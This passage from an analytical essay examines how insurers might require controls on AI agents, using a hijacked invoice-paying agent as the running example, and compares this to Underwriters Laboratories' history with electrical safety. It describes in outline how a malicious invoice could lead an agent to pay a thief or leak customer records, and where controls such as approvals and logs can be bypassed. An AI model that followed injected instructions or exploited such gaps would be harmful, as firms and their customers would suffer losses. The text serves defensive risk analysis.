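| Design such as CaMeL | The leak, but not payment to a false account | Moderate or high for unpredictable work | Only with technical help |
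| Complete logs | Nothing directly | Low, apart from storage and legal exposure | Yes, by reconstructing a payment |

Under the rule of two, the firm would have to divide the work. One agent could read invoices and fill in a form with the supplier, amount and account number, and another could check those details against the firm's records and prepare the payment. The first agent would have no access to customer files or the bank, and the form would contain no free text. The firm would lose some flexibility, since the first agent couldn't look up a customer's order to answer a supplier's question.

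The wording of the rule also matters. Meta's version counts access to "sensitive systems", which includes the payment system, while Trout and colleagues' version refers only to non-public data. An agent that reads invoices and makes payments but can't see private records would satisfy their version and could still send $240,000 to a thief. An insurer that copied this wording into a policy would leave the firm exposed to the loss the insurer wanted to prevent.

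Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need recognised minimum standards for least privilege, especially where agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. The invoice agent might need one customer's record to check an order, but never all 40,000. This requirement limits the damage from a hijack more than it reduces the number of hijacks. The main drawback is the work of deciding what access the agent needs, and staff may grant extra access whenever a task fails.

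An IBM survey cited by Schwarcz and Wolff found that 97 per cent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. This is not strong support for least privilege without the same figure for companies that had no breach. If that figure were also 97 per cent, the survey would be no evidence of whether the controls work.

Human approval suits the invoice example best because it can stop both the payment and the email. It is affordable only if the firm applies it selectively. If the firm makes 10,000 payments a year, checking them all at $20 each would cost $200,000, nearly five times the expected loss of $42,000. Reviewers would also be more likely to approve payments without reading them. Limiting the check to payments to new accounts and emails with customer records keeps the number of reviews manageable, but the bank must also treat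 a change to an existing supplier's account as a new account. The reviewer should confirm the details through a phone number the firm already holds, because the thief controls anything written on the invoice.

A design such as CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads the invoice, should prevent the leak even if no reviewer is paying attention. But some useful work can't be planned in advance. An invoice might refer to a revised order in an attachment, and an agent that plans first may have to stop and ask what to do. Trout and colleagues consider such guarantees reasonable for high-risk sectors such as finance but possibly excessive elsewhere. An underwriter can't verify the design from a questionnaire, so an outside specialist would need to inspect it and then check that updates hadn't weakened it.

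Insurers can use logs to check whether the other requirements still work, though logs don't stop a payment themselves. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers or cloud companies share records of how often an agent takes high-impact actions and whether the safeguards that call for human intervention are working. If the invoice agent made 25 payments to new accounts last month and the log contains no approvals, the insurer can call the firm before a thief finds the gap. The firm would have to agree to share this information, and detailed logs could expose confidential business information or help customers sue the firm after a leak.

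For this agent, an insurer should first require approvals that the bank and email system enforce, narrow access to customer records, and logs showing that both controls work. These requirements remain useful when the model changes. The rule of two is good for identifying agents that need more scrutiny, but requiring it could rule out many jobs firms want agents to do. A stricter design could earn a further discount where the possible losses justify its cost.

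Trout and colleagues also propose auditing a firm twice, with time between the audits to fix any problems. A firm that doesn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. This seems more likely to improve security than refusing cover immediately, since the insurer can explain what is wrong and the firm has a deadline to fix it.

### The Underwriters Laboratories precedent

Insurers have helped make a new technology safer before. In 1894 American property insurers, worried about fires from electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Trout and colleagues say the UL mark became an informal test of whether something was insurable, although the law did not require it. Retailers and wholesale buyers looked for it too. Electrical codes written by the National Fire Protection Association, which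 insurers also founded, later required certain products to have certification from UL or another approved body.

In 1995, for example, UL investigated devices that cut off the current when they detect dangerous electrical arcs. It issued a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the devices in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 27 per cent. Other improvements in wiring and appliances probably account for part of the fall.

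UL had an easier job than anyone certifying AI agents. Attackers look for new ways to hijack an agent after developers fix old ones, whereas electrical hazards don't adapt to safety measures. UL could test one lamp and learn about thousands made to the same design, and those lamps stayed the same after people bought them. Two firms can buy the same agent and give it completely different permissions, and a model update can change both agents overnight.

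Shops and wholesale buyers also gave manufacturers a reason to seek the UL mark, even when an insurer did not require it. Deployers of AI agents would need similar pressure from large customers or banks, because they can otherwise choose an insurer that asks for less. A bank could, for example, require separate approval before software releases a payment to a new account, which would also protect uninsured firms.

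The arc-detection device took about four years to go from investigation to legal requirement. Trout and colleagues want standards for agents to change much faster, and the AIUC-1 standard already changes quarterly. Frequent changes make it harder for firms to know what they must do and for insurers to learn which version reduced losses.

Some parts of an agent system could still have a more stable standard. A payment gateway can block a transfer to a new account whichever model requested it, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current whichever appliance is at fault. A laboratory could test that gateway once and certify it for many firms, as long as the agent had no other way to pay.
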